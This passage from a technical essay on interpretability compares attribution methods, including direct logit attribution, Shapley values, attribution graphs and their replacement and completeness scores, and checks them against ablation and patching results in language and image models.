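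The toy model can show the same effect. Suppose H2 still contributes 0 when H1 is absent and −3 when H1 contributes 5, but near this point H2 subtracts 2 more logits for each extra logit from H1. The table of groups stays the same, so DLA still assigns 5 to H1, and H1's Shapley value is still 3.5. Yet strengthening H1 slightly would reduce A's lead.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions fail on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images. Bilodeau and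 colleagues also proved that attributions can fail in very simple models. For functions of the form *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn at random, and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

These results don't undermine DLA's narrower claim about direct effects, because the frozen last step is linear. It is risky to use a contribution to predict how the whole network will behave, because the whole network isn't linear. To learn that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and observing the output. In one of their examples, about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of real sensitivities to ten features without any false alarms.

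Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Their own theorem uses "complete" in yet another sense. It concerns rankings that place every feature, and shows that no such ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining when features are correlated. It has no bearing on whether contributions should add up. (The completeness scores of attribution graphs, which the next section covers, are different again.)

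Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any complete, linear method that gives no credit to irrelevant features must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a mild continuity condition, the function's curvature bounds the remainder. For a linear function there is no remainder, so all such methods agree, as proved above. For a nearly linear function they give similar answers, so they may share the known weaknesses of gradient times input, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

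They also show that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. If a model always outputs 7, no feature affects the output, so each should get zero credit, but completeness requires the credits to add up to 7. A model's final bias raises the same problem for raw logits, so it needs its own entry. Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead keep only linearity and build attributions up from very simple functions.

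### What completeness is good for

The main argument for completeness is that it gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution (*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, 2023). Without it, a score of 5 for H1 has no definite unit. If the scores must sum to a lead of 3 logits, H1 contributes 5 logits and a score of −3 offsets part of that. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) likewise argues that each attribution can stand for a portion of the change in output because the method accounts for all of that change. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the number itself, as an insurer does when a model sets a premium, and less when they only want the top label.

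Checking the sum can also reveal omissions. If an analyst forgot H2, the remaining contributions would add up to 6 instead of 3, and the missing −3 would be obvious. But forgetting two components that contribute 5 and −5 would leave the total unchanged.

Dividing a fixed total also prevents some kinds of double counting, such as when leave-one-out gave 72 units of credit for a product of 24. A complete method can raise one component's credit only by lowering another's.

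An attribution method that satisfies completeness can find causes that ablation misses. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output reaches its maximum of 1 once the inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either changes nothing, and both gradients are zero. DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5, because the output rose from 0 to 1 and the attributions must add up to that change. Backup heads create the same situation in a language model.

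Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether these advantages justify requiring completeness. Some would abandon it, arguing that no sensible method delivers it and that a model's behavior near an arbitrary baseline shouldn't affect the explanation. Others think that credits without a fixed total hardly count as attributions. Averages are awkward baselines when credits must add up across several layers, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output on the average input. For example, a neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise would average 0.5 over inputs of −1 and 1, but it outputs 0 for the average input of 0. Credits measured from the average input therefore don't add up to the neuron's change from its average output.

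Weiss Haddad and colleagues take a middle position, that completeness over the whole input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation but becomes useful when applied to many parts of the input. Their method hides random parts of an image and measures the difference between the model's response to the visible pixels and the total credit given to those pixels. They call this difference the completeness gap and adjust the credits to minimize the squared gaps. For instance, if a model recognizes an owl equally well in several partly hidden versions of an image, the credit has to concentrate on the region visible in all of them.

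The gaps can't all be zero in the toy model. H1 alone gives A a lead of 5 and H2 alone gives 0, but the two together give 2. Some sets of credits still fit the groups much better than others:

| Credits for H1, H2 and M | Groups with a gap | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| DLA: 5, −3, 1 | H2; H2 and M (3 logits each) | 18 |
| Shapley values: 3.5, −1.5, 1 | H1; H2; H1 and M; H2 and M (1.5 logits each) | 9 |
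| H2's credit passed back: 2, 0, 1 | H1; H1 and M (3 logits each) | 18 |
| Equal credit: 1, 1, 1 | H1; H1 and M (4 logits each); H2; H2 and M (1 logit each) | 34 |

All four rows are complete, but equal credit does far worse than the others. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among all complete credits, Shapley values minimize a weighted sum of squared gaps. With three components the weights are equal, so Shapley values have the smallest total.

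Shapley values have the smallest total, but for each removal another method predicts the lead better. Removing H2 gives a lead of 3 + 3 = 6, as DLA implies, while Shapley values imply 4.5. Removing H1 gives a lead of 3 − 2 = 1, as passing the credit back implies, while DLA implies −2 and Shapley values imply −0.5.

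## What do shares mean when they are traced back through many layers?

H1 can write 5 logits for A only because of what it read from earlier components, which depended on still earlier ones. To explain those logits starting from the prompt, we have to pass credit back through all these steps. Each step multiplies one share by another, so the earlier choices about signs and denominators apply again at every layer.

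### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method for tracing shares back through many layers and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces a graph for one prompt, in which nodes represent parts of the computation and edges represent the direct effect of one part on another.

MLPs are hard to trace through because they are non-linear and their neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The method therefore replaces them with a transcoder, a separately trained network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder has far more units, called features, than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, and many features correspond to something a person can recognize. A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature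 reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

When the largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features, replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term to each reconstructed MLP output so that it equals the real one, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales at their recorded values. The corrected model produces exactly the original logits on that prompt.

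Its graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, since nothing in the graph explains them. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

edge = activation of *s* × linear weight from *s* to *t*

The weight covers every route from *s* to *t* that goes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. Leaving biases aside, the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation (its value before the activation function), and the edges into a logit add up to the logit.

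This applies the arithmetic of DLA to each feature as well as to the output. But attention heads have no nodes of their own, so the 5 logits that DLA attributes to H1 would go to the features, embeddings and error terms whose output H1 carried.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe each edge in *circuit-tracer*, their open-source implementation of the method, as an exact direct effect, given the frozen parts. The software can find all the edges into a node with one backward pass. By default, it starts from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It also accepts a logit difference, which avoids the arbitrary zero point of a single logit.

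### From edges to influence

An edge into a logit is measured in logits, and an edge into a feature in units of that feature's preactivation, so an analyst has to convert each edge to a fraction of its target's input before combining edges along a path.

Signed fractions would quickly get out of hand. H1's share of A's lead is 5/3, and four steps in a row with that share would multiply to 7.7, or 770%. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of every edge, or by setting negative edges to zero, and then scaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

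*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The strength of a path is the product of the fractions along it. *A* holds the strengths of one-step paths, *A*² holds the summed strengths of two-step paths, and so on. The influence of one node on another is the total strength of all the paths between them. When the graph has several output logits, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

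Suppose A's 3-logit lead comes from three edges: 5 from feature F, −3 from an error node and 1 from feature G. F's preactivation of 10 consists of 8 from the embeddings and 2 from a second error node. G gets all its input from the embeddings.

| Influence on A's lead | Absolute values | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 56% | 83% |
| Feature G | 11% | 17% |
| Error node with the −3 edge | 33% | 0% |
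| Error node that feeds F | 11% | 17% |
| Embeddings | 56% | 83% |

The error node that carries −3 accounts for a third of the influence when we take absolute values, but none when we set negative edges to zero. Without that node, A would lead by 6 instead of 3. Setting negative edges to zero can therefore hide an error that affects the result and make the graph look better explained than it is. Taking absolute values includes the error but doesn't show that it reduces A's lead.

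The columns add up to more than 100% because influence is counted again at each step back. F's 56% includes credit that passes back to the embeddings and the second error node, so adding F to the embeddings would count some of it twice. The absolute-value column totals 167%, so F's 56% is about a third of the total. When analysts prune a graph to the nodes that supply "80% of total influence", they are using a share of this larger total.

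Influence also differs from both the direct effect and the total effect. Suppose F contributes 5 logits, G contributes 1, and the −3 comes from a third feature whose only input is F. With absolute values, F has an influence of 5/9 + 3/9, or 89%. Removing F would remove only 2 of A's 3 logits (67%) if the third feature responded in proportion, as H2 does to H1. The influence is higher because it adds the absolute values of F's two routes, which have opposite effects on A.

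### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores, replacement and completeness, measure how much of a graph depends on features rather than on unexplained error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to multi-turn conversations, describes replacement as the fraction of end-to-end paths that run "entirely through feature nodes". Completeness is the average fraction of a node's input that comes from features or embeddings, with nodes weighted by their influence.

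Every path traced back from the output ends at either an embedding or an error node. The influences of all the embeddings and error nodes therefore sum to 1, and the replacement score is the embeddings' part of that sum:

replacement = total influence of the embeddings

completeness = Σₜ *w*ₜ × (1 − *e*ₜ) / Σₜ *w*ₜ

Here *t* runs over the nodes that have inputs, *w*ₜ is the influence of node *t* on the output (1 for the output itself), and *e*ₜ is the fraction of its input that comes from error nodes. Despite its name, the completeness score has little to do with the completeness axiom. The edges in an attribution graph add up at any score, because the error nodes account for whatever the features miss.

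With absolute values, the example has a replacement score of 56% and a completeness score of 73%. The completeness score is calculated from the output, which has a weight of 1 and an error fraction of 33%; F, which has a weight of 0.56 and an error fraction of 20%; and G, which has a weight of 0.11 and no error. Setting negative edges to zero instead raises the replacement score to 83% and the completeness score to 92%.

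Replacement is the stricter score because an error anywhere on a path disqualifies all of it. Completeness gives partial credit for the steps that features do explain. The two are linked by the average number of steps from the output back to an embedding or error node:

1 − replacement = (average number of steps) × (1 − completeness)

In the example, the average is 1.67 steps, and 1.67 × 27% gives the missing 44%.

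This relation helps to interpret the comparison that Ameisen and colleagues make between two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Replacement for the MLPs | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Both graphs explain a typical step almost equally well. The scores imply that paths traced back average about two steps in the cross-layer graph and nearly three in the per-layer graph, so the per-layer paths have more chances to reach an error node. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7.

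Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the model. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapses this chain into features in layer 1. It also does not show a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the original model has this loop too, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to the model, and the replacement score would not reflect that.

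Scores also depend on which nodes count as explained. Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes and count the rest as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, stricter pruning had the following effect:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

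*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of both scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. These versions credit only features that the analyst has placed in a group with a shared meaning, so regrouping them can change a score even when the model, prompt and edges stay the same.

### Does influence predict the effect of an intervention?

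A graph could score perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism, because a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without computing it the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs against ablations in the original model.

In an experiment on 20 prompts, each feature was removed in turn to measure how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. Influence includes indirect paths, so this result fits the finding that direct contributions rank early components too low.

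Another experiment measured how removing one feature changed the activation of others. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72 on average, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. This supports using influence to rank features. It doesn't show that influence predicts whether one feature excites or inhibits another, because the test ignored signs.

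The tests were also less demanding than an ordinary ablation. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions, which prevented any response that depends on heads attending somewhere new. They also held MLP outputs fixed within the layers they edited. Under those conditions, the first link in a chain is almost certain to behave as the graph predicts, so the later links are the main test of the graph.

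A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers disturbed the original model and the corrected copy in the same way, then compared the changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The errors compounded from layer to layer, and grew much faster in the sizes of the changes than in their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a disturbance and the copy can't.

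Larger transcoders improved the replacement and completeness scores but made the errors in size worse, so better scores don't guarantee better predictions of what an intervention will do.

### What a complete graph can leave out

A more basic problem is that, with attention frozen, the graph includes what a head carried from one position to another but not why the head attended there. If H1 copies a name from earlier in the prompt and so adds 5 logits to A, the graph has edges worth 5 logits from that name. Those edges would be the same whether H1 had found the name by its meaning, by its position or by the word before it.

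Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this makes the graph nearly useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The main edges run from features for "Sally" at the first mention to the output. An explanation should include that "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt", but the graph omits this because it determined where the attention heads attended. Small models use the same mechanism, called induction, and earlier methods had already explained it.

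The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same gap. When asked when World War II ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945, and the graph traces its answer to the "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Even a replacement score of 100% would not mean that the graph included those steps, because the score counts error terms in the MLPs, and the missing steps are in the attention patterns.

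A graph of active features also leaves out inactive ones that matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph has no node for them unless the analyst suspects their role and adds them. Comparing the prompt with one about the unknown "Michael Batkin" reveals them.

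Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, responded to the attention problem by splitting attention scores into contributions too. Before the softmax, a head's score for a position depends on the residual stream at both the query and the key position:

score = *x*_query · *W* · *x*_key

If each *x* is a sum of features, a bias and an error term, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of query-side and key-side components, and these terms add up exactly to the score. In the Aunt Sally example, one important pair combines query-side features for finding the name of an aunt or uncle with key-side features that mark "Sally" as such a name.

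To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the key-side features only from those heads' attention calculations. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers think they needed so many heads because others compensated, as in the Hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

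For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to tokens with active features that mark a correct answer, in this case the tokens of option B. The researchers tested the role of these features by suppressing them on option B's tokens and adding them to the tokens of option A or C.

A share of an attention score, like a share of a logit, depends on an arbitrary zero point, because adding the same amount to every position's score changes nothing after the softmax. The terms that pair a query feature with the key-side bias add such a constant, so they can make up a large share of a score without affecting where the head attends. To explain why a head attends more to one position than another, an analyst would have to compare the terms at the two positions, just as a logit difference compares two tokens. Kamath and colleagues say their method provides the terms for every position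 but can't yet pick out the important competing ones automatically.

They also had to change the graph. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two layers, so it is hard to tell which heads carried an edge between distant layers. They therefore placed features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and splits exactly into a part for each head, a part for the MLP and a part that passes straight through. But these features do not replace the MLPs, so the MLP part relies on gradients, which may be accurate only very close to the prompt under study.

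### Passing credit through a non-linear step

The problem with gradients is easy to see in a unit that squares its input. Suppose the input is 3, made up of 5, −3 and 1, so the output is 9. Two common rules divide that output differently:

| Rule | Multiplier | Credit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6, the slope at 3 | 30, −18, 6 | 18 |
| Fixed ratio of output to input | 9/3 = 3 | 15, −9, 3 | 9 |

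Freezing the slope gives the right answer for a very small change in the input but doesn't conserve the total. The simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation freezes the ratio instead, which conserves the total but gives the wrong answer for a small change. Neither rule predicts the effect of removing the 5, which would leave an input of −2 and lower the output by 5, to 4.

Attribution graphs avoid the choice by making the feature a node. The edges into it account for its preactivation and the edges out of it start from its activation, so no signed credit crosses the activation function. The influence calculation does cross it, and relies on the assumption that a feature's importance belongs to its inputs in proportion to the sizes of their edges. Because of this assumption, the influences of the embeddings and error nodes always sum to 1, and influence isn't measured in logits.

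An analyst can trace contributions forward, by splitting the residual stream into parts and pushing each one through the later layers, or backward, by starting from the logit. If both calculations freeze the same quantities so that every step is linear, they multiply the same matrices and give the same contributions. The interpretation therefore depends on what the method freezes. Working backward takes less computation when finding all the sources of one output, and working forward takes less when following one source to many outputs.

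The lookup method of Chen, Plaat and van Stein, which repeatedly identified layer 0 in the name task, traces credit back through attention without holding the attention pattern fixed. It treats both attention and MLPs as lookups, in which a score selects a stored vector, and divides the score among the earlier components that produced it. Credit can therefore reach a component that only influenced where a head attended. But the method doesn't conserve total credit. The floor under its denominators makes the toy model's shares add up to only 42%, so two such steps would leave 17% of the original credit.

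### Larger gaps from smaller totals

Tracing also adds new denominators, since every node has its own total. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) show how this can distort a comparison between models. They built attribution graphs for models that generate images by removing noise in a series of steps. These models process the image and the text prompt in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature's preactivation at one step, rather than a logit.

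Before any pruning, the contributions should add up exactly to the preactivation minus its constant part. To save computation, the researchers drop edges smaller than 0.001, and together these leave a gap:

relative gap = abs(sum of contributions − total) / abs(total)

The sum here includes error nodes, so the gap comes only from what the thresholds removed. The medians for two versions of the FLUX.1 image generator are below, along with the Spearman correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

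| Features explained | Relative gap | Missing amount | Total | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image stream | 6.5% | 3.10 | 50.5 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text stream | 4.2% | 1.25 | 41.7 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image stream | 20.3% | 2.55 | 11.8 | 0.64 |

The [dev] graphs look about three times less complete than the [schnell] image graphs, but the amount missing from them is slightly smaller. Almost all of the difference comes from the [dev] total, which is less than a quarter of the [schnell] total of 50.5. Against that larger total, the missing 2.55 would be a gap of about 5%. A third model, SD3.5-medium, has a median gap of 42.6%, but the total is below 2 in 45 of its 80 graphs, so a missing amount of less than one unit is a large percentage.

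A higher percentage can also mean that more is missing. Within [schnell], the image graphs have a larger percentage gap than the text graphs because they are missing about 2.5 times as much, although their slightly larger total narrows the difference in percentages. The percentages alone would not distinguish a larger missing amount from a smaller total.

Mazur and colleagues also report what makes up the rest of each total after pruning. In the [schnell] text graphs, features supply an average of 84% and error nodes 3.5%. In the image graphs, features supply 46% and error nodes 30%, with the rest coming from the model's inputs and from edges that the method dropped. They conclude that an image graph accounts for only about half of what it is supposed to explain. Because these shares are signed, the 3.5% is a net figure and could include larger errors that partly cancel.

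By this measure the text graphs are much more complete than the image graphs, yet their influences match the ranking of ablation effects less well (0.56 against 0.69). Mazur and colleagues attribute this to weak connections, whose effects can differ by a factor of ten or more at the same predicted influence. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which the strongest connections dominate, is almost the same for text and images. A graph in which features supply more of the total can therefore have less accurate connections between them.

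Graphs with large gaps can still help in choosing which features to change. The image models tend to make some objects red even when the prompt asks for another color. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct this by strongly reversing one feature together with three companion features. In [dev], on images that had come out red, companions chosen from the attribution graph produced the requested color in 82% of cases and destroyed the object in 7%. Companions chosen because they were often active at the same time as the target feature produced the requested color in 63% of cases and destroyed the object in 31%. In [schnell], where the relative gap is far smaller, the graph's advantage in producing the requested color was also smaller, at 79% against 72%.

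## How well do contribution scores predict what happens when components are changed?

In the toy model, H1, H2 and M contribute 5, −3 and 1 logits to A's lead over B, and removing them one at a time reduces that lead by 2, −3 and 1 logits. If we keep the signs, the components rank in the same order by contribution and by effect, so the Spearman correlation is 1. If we compare only sizes, H1 ranks first by contribution but H2 ranks first by effect, and the correlation drops to 0.5.

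Several studies published in 2026 compare contribution scores with the effects of changing components in real networks. The correlations they report range from strongly positive to negative, partly because the studies test different scores and interventions and measure agreement differently.

### Late contributions and early effects

The most negative result comes from *reward-lens*, which tested two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, or 64 components if we count each attention layer and each MLP as one. The test used one pair of answers from each of three categories. It ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected answer, and recorded the change in reward. The Spearman correlations between the size of this change and the size of the component's direct contribution were:

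| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations have p-values below 0.05, and all three are negative. But each p-value is based on the 64 components for a single pair of answers, so we can't infer from it what would happen on other pairs. Testing more pairs is slow, because patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for calculating the contributions.

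On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers have the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward) but almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effects come from the MLPs in the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

Depth explains part of this mismatch. The library calculates contributions only at the final position, but it patches a component at every position. An early MLP's output at earlier positions therefore doesn't count toward its contribution, even though the patch changes all of that output.

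The effect of 30.31 is also suspiciously large, since Skywork's rewards for the two answers differ by only 6.4 units on average in this category. The patch probably did more than carry over whatever makes the rejected answer worse, because it left the later layers with a mixture of two different texts.

*reward-lens* explains the small effects of the late MLPs by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for what the patch removes. That can't explain the last MLP, because no component comes after it. A more plausible explanation is that contribution scores and patching use different baselines. If the last MLP writes almost the same large vector for both answers, its contribution measured from zero is large, but swapping one output for the other changes little. In both models, this MLP is among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category, as we would expect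 if much of its contribution were constant.

The result also depends on the type of correlation used. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, the Spearman correlation of 0.125 is not significant, but the Pearson correlation is 0.42 (p = 0.0005). With only 64 components, one extreme value can produce most of a Pearson correlation.

### Hundreds of heads with no effect

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* found much better agreement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored all 1,024 attention heads on 200 prompts from the name task and compared the scores with the effects of patching each head:

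| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all heads | 0.80 |
| Overlap between the top 20 heads by score and by effect | 70% |
| Spearman correlation, heads with a real effect | 0.905 |
| Spearman correlation, all heads | 0.39 |

The scores include a head's indirect effects through later layers. The method starts from the answer's unembedding vector and works backward through those layers, using linear approximations to estimate how they would pass on or transform the head's output. In the toy model, such a score would account for H2 partly canceling H1. The good agreement is therefore evidence for including indirect paths, not for DLA, which measures only direct contributions.

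The last two rows of the table look contradictory, but they fit together. About 900 of the heads have almost no effect, and tiny amounts of noise determine how they rank among themselves. Suppose a score ranked the other 124 heads perfectly, put them at the same ends of the list as their effects do, and ordered the 900 at random. We would then expect a Spearman correlation over all heads of

1 − (900³ − 900) / (1,024³ − 1,024) ≈ 0.32

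A correlation of 0.39 over all heads is thus compatible with a nearly perfect ranking of the heads that matter.

However, the 0.905 overstates how well the score works in practice. It was computed only on heads with a real effect, and an analyst who has only the scores doesn't know which heads those are. The restriction also leaves out every head with a high score and no effect, the main kind of error in the reward models. The 70% overlap is more useful here because it means six of the 20 highest-scoring heads were not among the 20 with the largest effects.

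Near-zero components can't explain the negative correlations in *reward-lens*. Ordering them at random pulls a correlation toward zero but doesn't make it reliably negative.

### Contributions from the right part of the text

The same contribution can mean different things depending on what a head read to produce it. Gema and colleagues account for this in their score for heads that find an answer in a long text. Each text has 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and contains one sentence from which the model must infer the answer. A head's score is its direct contribution to the answer token from positions inside that sentence, minus its average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere.

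To ablate a head, they replaced its query with an average one, so the head no longer searched for anything specific to the prompt. They then measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 new texts. In Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by contribution from the relevant sentence | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by attention to the relevant sentence | 0.148 |
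| Top 50 by an older test for literal copying | 0.292 |
| Random heads (various numbers) | 0.358 to 0.402 |

The damage was fairly specific. The model could still recall facts from training and do simple arithmetic after losing the top-scoring heads.

Removing heads that push toward the answer is bound to make the answer less likely, so the result could be circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing just as strongly to the answer, but from other parts of the text. In all six models tested, this did no more harm than ablating random heads.

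This control is useful but leaves two gaps. A negative score can also mean that a head attends to the right sentence but lowers the answer's logit, as a copy-suppression head might. And replacing the query changes only where a head attends, so a head that contributes the same amount wherever it attends would still contribute after the ablation. Replacing the outputs of heads whose large positive contributions come from elsewhere would answer the skeptic's objection more directly.

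Attention was sometimes a better guide than contribution for choosing which heads to ablate. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the top 20 heads by attention lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, while ablating the top 20 by contribution lowered it only to 0.369. Correcting the contribution scores with a tuned lens closed much of the gap for large groups of heads but made the choice of the first few heads worse.

The scores predicted the effects of single heads poorly, even where ablating the whole group destroyed performance. The researchers ran a denoising experiment on two models, copying one head at a time from a run with the relevant sentence into a run without it. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the top-scoring heads matter as a group, but that the list doesn't identify individually important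 heads. Backup heads would produce this pattern.

### Size and direction

A score can predict the size of a component's effect without predicting its direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested size and direction separately. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into features much as a transcoder does, to the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They then trained two classifiers, called probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones using these features. Finally, they used SHAP and other methods to attribute the probes' outputs to individual features.

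The causal test increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 at the last token of a review and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives the Spearman correlations with this change. An asterisk marks those that remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
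| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP slightly predicts the size of the effect of changing a component but not its direction, while the probe's weights slightly predict the direction but not the size. Xie and Al-Moubayed count six significant results among 15 tests, but SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input are mathematically identical for a linear probe, so one of those results appears three times. Counting the three methods as one leaves four significant results among 11 tests. When they repeated the test on random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction.

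For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed much more closely with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they identify the features that matter.

SHAP may get the direction wrong because of its baseline. With the linear probe, SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to its average activation over 100 background reviews. The table averages these scores over 2,000 other reviews from the same dataset, where the feature's average activation is nearly the same, so the sign of a score depends mostly on which reviews happened to be in the background set. The size of the score is still informative, because features with large weights and variable activations tend to have larger chance differences between the two sets.

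Scores for individual reviews avoid this averaging, but among active features they predicted only the direction of ablation effects better than averaged scores did. With the neural probe, their correlation with direction was 0.094, compared with −0.438 for averaged scores, while their correlation with size was 0.077, compared with 0.371. When inactive features were included, individual scores also appeared better at predicting size, with a correlation of 0.345 compared with −0.223. Many features are inactive in any given review, and ablating them does nothing. Only individual scores can reflect which features these are. Components with no effect can therefore make a score look better than it is, as well as worse.

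Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the features whose activation had changed. It scored a changed feature higher than an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word instead, the figure was 52%, close to guessing, even though GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of those cases.

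These results may understate SHAP's accuracy, because SHAP was used to explain the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2's relative scores for two words. Even a perfect explanation of a probe could predict GPT-2's behavior badly if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

Ignoring direction also affects tests in which researchers restore components one by one. In the toy model, restoring only H1 and then M brings A's lead to 6, twice the original, before restoring H2 brings it back to 3. Something similar happened with *Layer-wise Target Propagation* on the name task, where restoring components in order of score raised the right name's probability above 140% of normal, and it fell again once the opposing components returned. The test gives a single score for the whole curve, and the fall lowered that score to 87, below the 93 for ranking heads by how active they were. The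 method's approximations may also have lowered the score.

### From single scores to a group of components

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, conclude that direct logit attribution mainly captures correlation rather than cause. But they use the term for patching out one component at a time and measuring the change in the logit, which is an intervention and gives a total effect. DLA as defined here would not even apply to the components they studied. Their model, NeSymReS, takes a set of data points and writes a formula that fits them. They examined its encoder, whose outputs reach the logits only through a separate decoder.

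Their experiment is still a good test of whether individual effects can identify a circuit. They replaced each encoder component's output with its average, then restored components in order of individual effect and checked whether the model could again write formulas containing a sine. Restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all of the encoder's components to recover.

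When van Breda and Acar searched for whole groups of components instead, the smallest circuits they found for sine under the same kind of patching had 52 and 57 components. No ordering could be expected to succeed with far fewer, so the result for the first 50 components is weaker evidence against the ranking than it seems. The ranking's main weakness is that it needed many more components than these circuits contain. Components that work only in combination, like the two heads of an AND gate, could cause this.

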